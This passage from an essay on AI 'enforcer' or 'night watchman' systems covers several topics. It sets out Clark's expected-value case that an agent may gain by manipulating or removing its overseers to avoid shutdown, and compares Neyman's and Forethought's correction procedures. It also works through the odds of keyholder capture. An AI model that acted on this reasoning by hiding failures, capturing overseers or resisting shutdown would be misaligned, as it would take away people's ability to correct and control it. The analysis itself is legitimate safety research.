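which for the example enforcer is 10% of 29 points, or 2.9. This holds whether the goal is paperclips or preventing pandemics. Clark says that the result is nearly true by definition, and that the interesting part is what the agent does about the cost.

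It could accept the cost, make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or remove them. Removing humanity would usually be a poor choice, since people supply the electricity, hardware and maintenance the agent depends on. Removing only its overseers would lose it much less. Influence is quieter. Leaving out a term for any damage the campaign does to the agent's own supplies, Clark's formula for what an attempt gains is

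R = q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ the expected loss it recovers if it does, c the effort, p the chance that the attempt provokes an intervention, and d′ the loss from that intervention. Suppose a campaign has a 50% chance of cutting the risk of shutdown from 10% to 2%, which would recover 2.32 points. The effort takes 0.1 points, and if people notice the campaign, they will certainly shut the enforcer down. The campaign is worthwhile if the chance of provoking a shutdown is below about 4%. Overseers could discourage such campaigns by getting better at detecting manipulation, but an enforcer that is also their main source of information would have many subtle ways to manipulate them.

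Clark distinguishes earning trust from capturing the overseers. An enforcer that behaves well in full view for twenty years makes a shutdown less likely because its overseers have good reason to leave it alone. Hiding its failures would also make a shutdown less likely. The overseers can't tell which is happening by watching the enforcer, so they would need information that doesn't come from it.

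Benevolence wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from capturing its overseers. Clark considers an AI that wants everybody to flourish and counts manipulating a person as a harm to that person. If about 20,000 people in laboratories and regulators can override it, they are roughly 2.5 in every million people alive. The harm of manipulating them is so small compared with everybody's welfare that it would deter the AI only when manipulation brought a negligible benefit. Clark assumes that the AI's goal adds up everybody's welfare, and the result fails if the goal forbids manipulation or counts the loss of control as a harm to everyone. An enforcer whose mandate lists only prohibitions would lack even this small deterrent, because its mandate gives no weight to anybody's welfare.

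The argument has an exception when an agent expects its overseers to catch its mistakes. The agent can then benefit from intervention, even if it is certain of its goal. Designers would therefore want an enforcer to have an accurate view of its own error rate. This might be easy early on, because it would make many errors. As it improved, it would gain less from oversight, while a mistaken shutdown would set back its goal just as much.

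### Who may correct the enforcer

The night watchman in Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would accept new duties or retirement only through agreed procedures that require a consensus of the major powers. Neyman prefers not to name those powers in the rules, because naming the United States and China would keep them important even if few people lived there in a hundred years, as if a treaty that once gave the Vatican great power were still in force.

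If the major powers aren't named, somebody has to decide which countries count. If a large country split in two, recognizing both halves would add another vote that could block a shutdown, so an enforcer that made the decision could protect itself by recognizing more countries. Neyman suggests that a panel of people, AIs or people with AI assistance could settle ambiguities in the rules, much as courts do. He also suggests that the night watchman could simulate a panel and follow its verdict, or work out what a fair bargain between the powers would be. A human panel is better for questions about the enforcer's own shutdown, since a simulation would let the enforcer judge its own case.

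Neyman wants the major powers to be able to verify that nobody has put a backdoor into the night watchman, because a hidden way to control it would make the agreed procedures worthless. He thinks the powers might have to settle for mostly trusting the process.

In Forethought's plan, each nightwatchman would take updates from "legitimate authorities". If everybody voted to add a prohibition, the nightwatchmen in every star system would change their policy. If somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, they would all receive the information and start guarding against it. Messages between galaxies take millions of years, so a nightwatchman would have to decide for itself whether an order that old was genuine and still represented what people wanted.

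Forethought warns that a code could block moral and social progress if it covers too much and is too hard to change. If it is too minimal or too easy to change, rogue actors would be able to get around it or rewrite it. Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever, and would delay sending out probes until people had reflected carefully on the code.

An enforcer could keep a bad rule in force much longer than any government has, because officials retire, courts reinterpret old laws, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could make a nightwatchman perfectly reliable, but the same techniques would preserve a mistake in its code. Neyman's objection to early claims on space also applies to a mandate that binds later generations and that nobody can amend. He imagines that England had signed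 a treaty in 1700 giving it the entire Milky Way beyond Earth in exchange for Canada. Nobody would feel bound by it today, because the powers of 1700 didn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away.

### What the key is worth

Making the enforcer easy to correct is also dangerous, because whoever can rewrite it controls its power. If the enforcer had a decisive strategic advantage, they would control the whole world. A plotter could gain that control by getting access to rewrite the enforcer, without having to defeat it.

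The usual defense is to divide the key among several people. Suppose there are nine keyholders, each with a 5% chance of coming under a plotter's control over some period and a 90% chance of supporting a justified correction.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that plotters control enough of them | Chance that a justified correction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 of 9 | About 1 in 30,000 | 99.9% |
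| 7 of 9 | About 1 in 39 million | 95% |
| 9 of 9 | About 1 in 500 billion | 39% |

A rule of five or seven looks far better than either extreme, and Neyman's consensus rule, in the bottom row, would block most justified corrections. But the figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If one government can threaten five of them, the chance in the second row becomes the chance that this government turns bad, which might be several percent. The enforcer could also influence all nine at once through the reports they all read, and Clark's argument suggests that nine people would be an easy target. A vote by everybody would be harder to sway, though the voters would still depend on what the enforcer told them about the danger.

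A stolen key is also more dangerous if it can rewrite the mandate than if it can only switch the enforcer off. Rewriting the mandate gives the thief the enforcer's robots, cameras and authority, whereas switching it off leaves the world unprotected but the thief still has to supply the virus or the army himself. So designers could require seven keyholders to rewrite the mandate and only two to pause the enforcer for 30 days. Plotters would then have about a 7% chance of controlling enough keyholders to force a pause. In the resource model, a month without an enforcer adds less than 0.1 percentage points of risk, but only if the plotters don't know when it will happen. Plotters who caused the pause would have their virus ready, so human inspectors would have to keep working while the enforcer was off.

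A pause would also give the overseers time to find out what had gone wrong before anybody gained the power to rewrite the mandate. It would work only if the enforcer accepted it, and no technical proposal yet guarantees that for a system that must also resist thieves. If the enforcer did accept, the remaining danger would depend heavily on how much it could see and control. A thief who rewrote an enforcer that only checked DNA orders would get a list of biologists' purchases and the power to approve or block them. That would be dangerous, but governments could still fight back.
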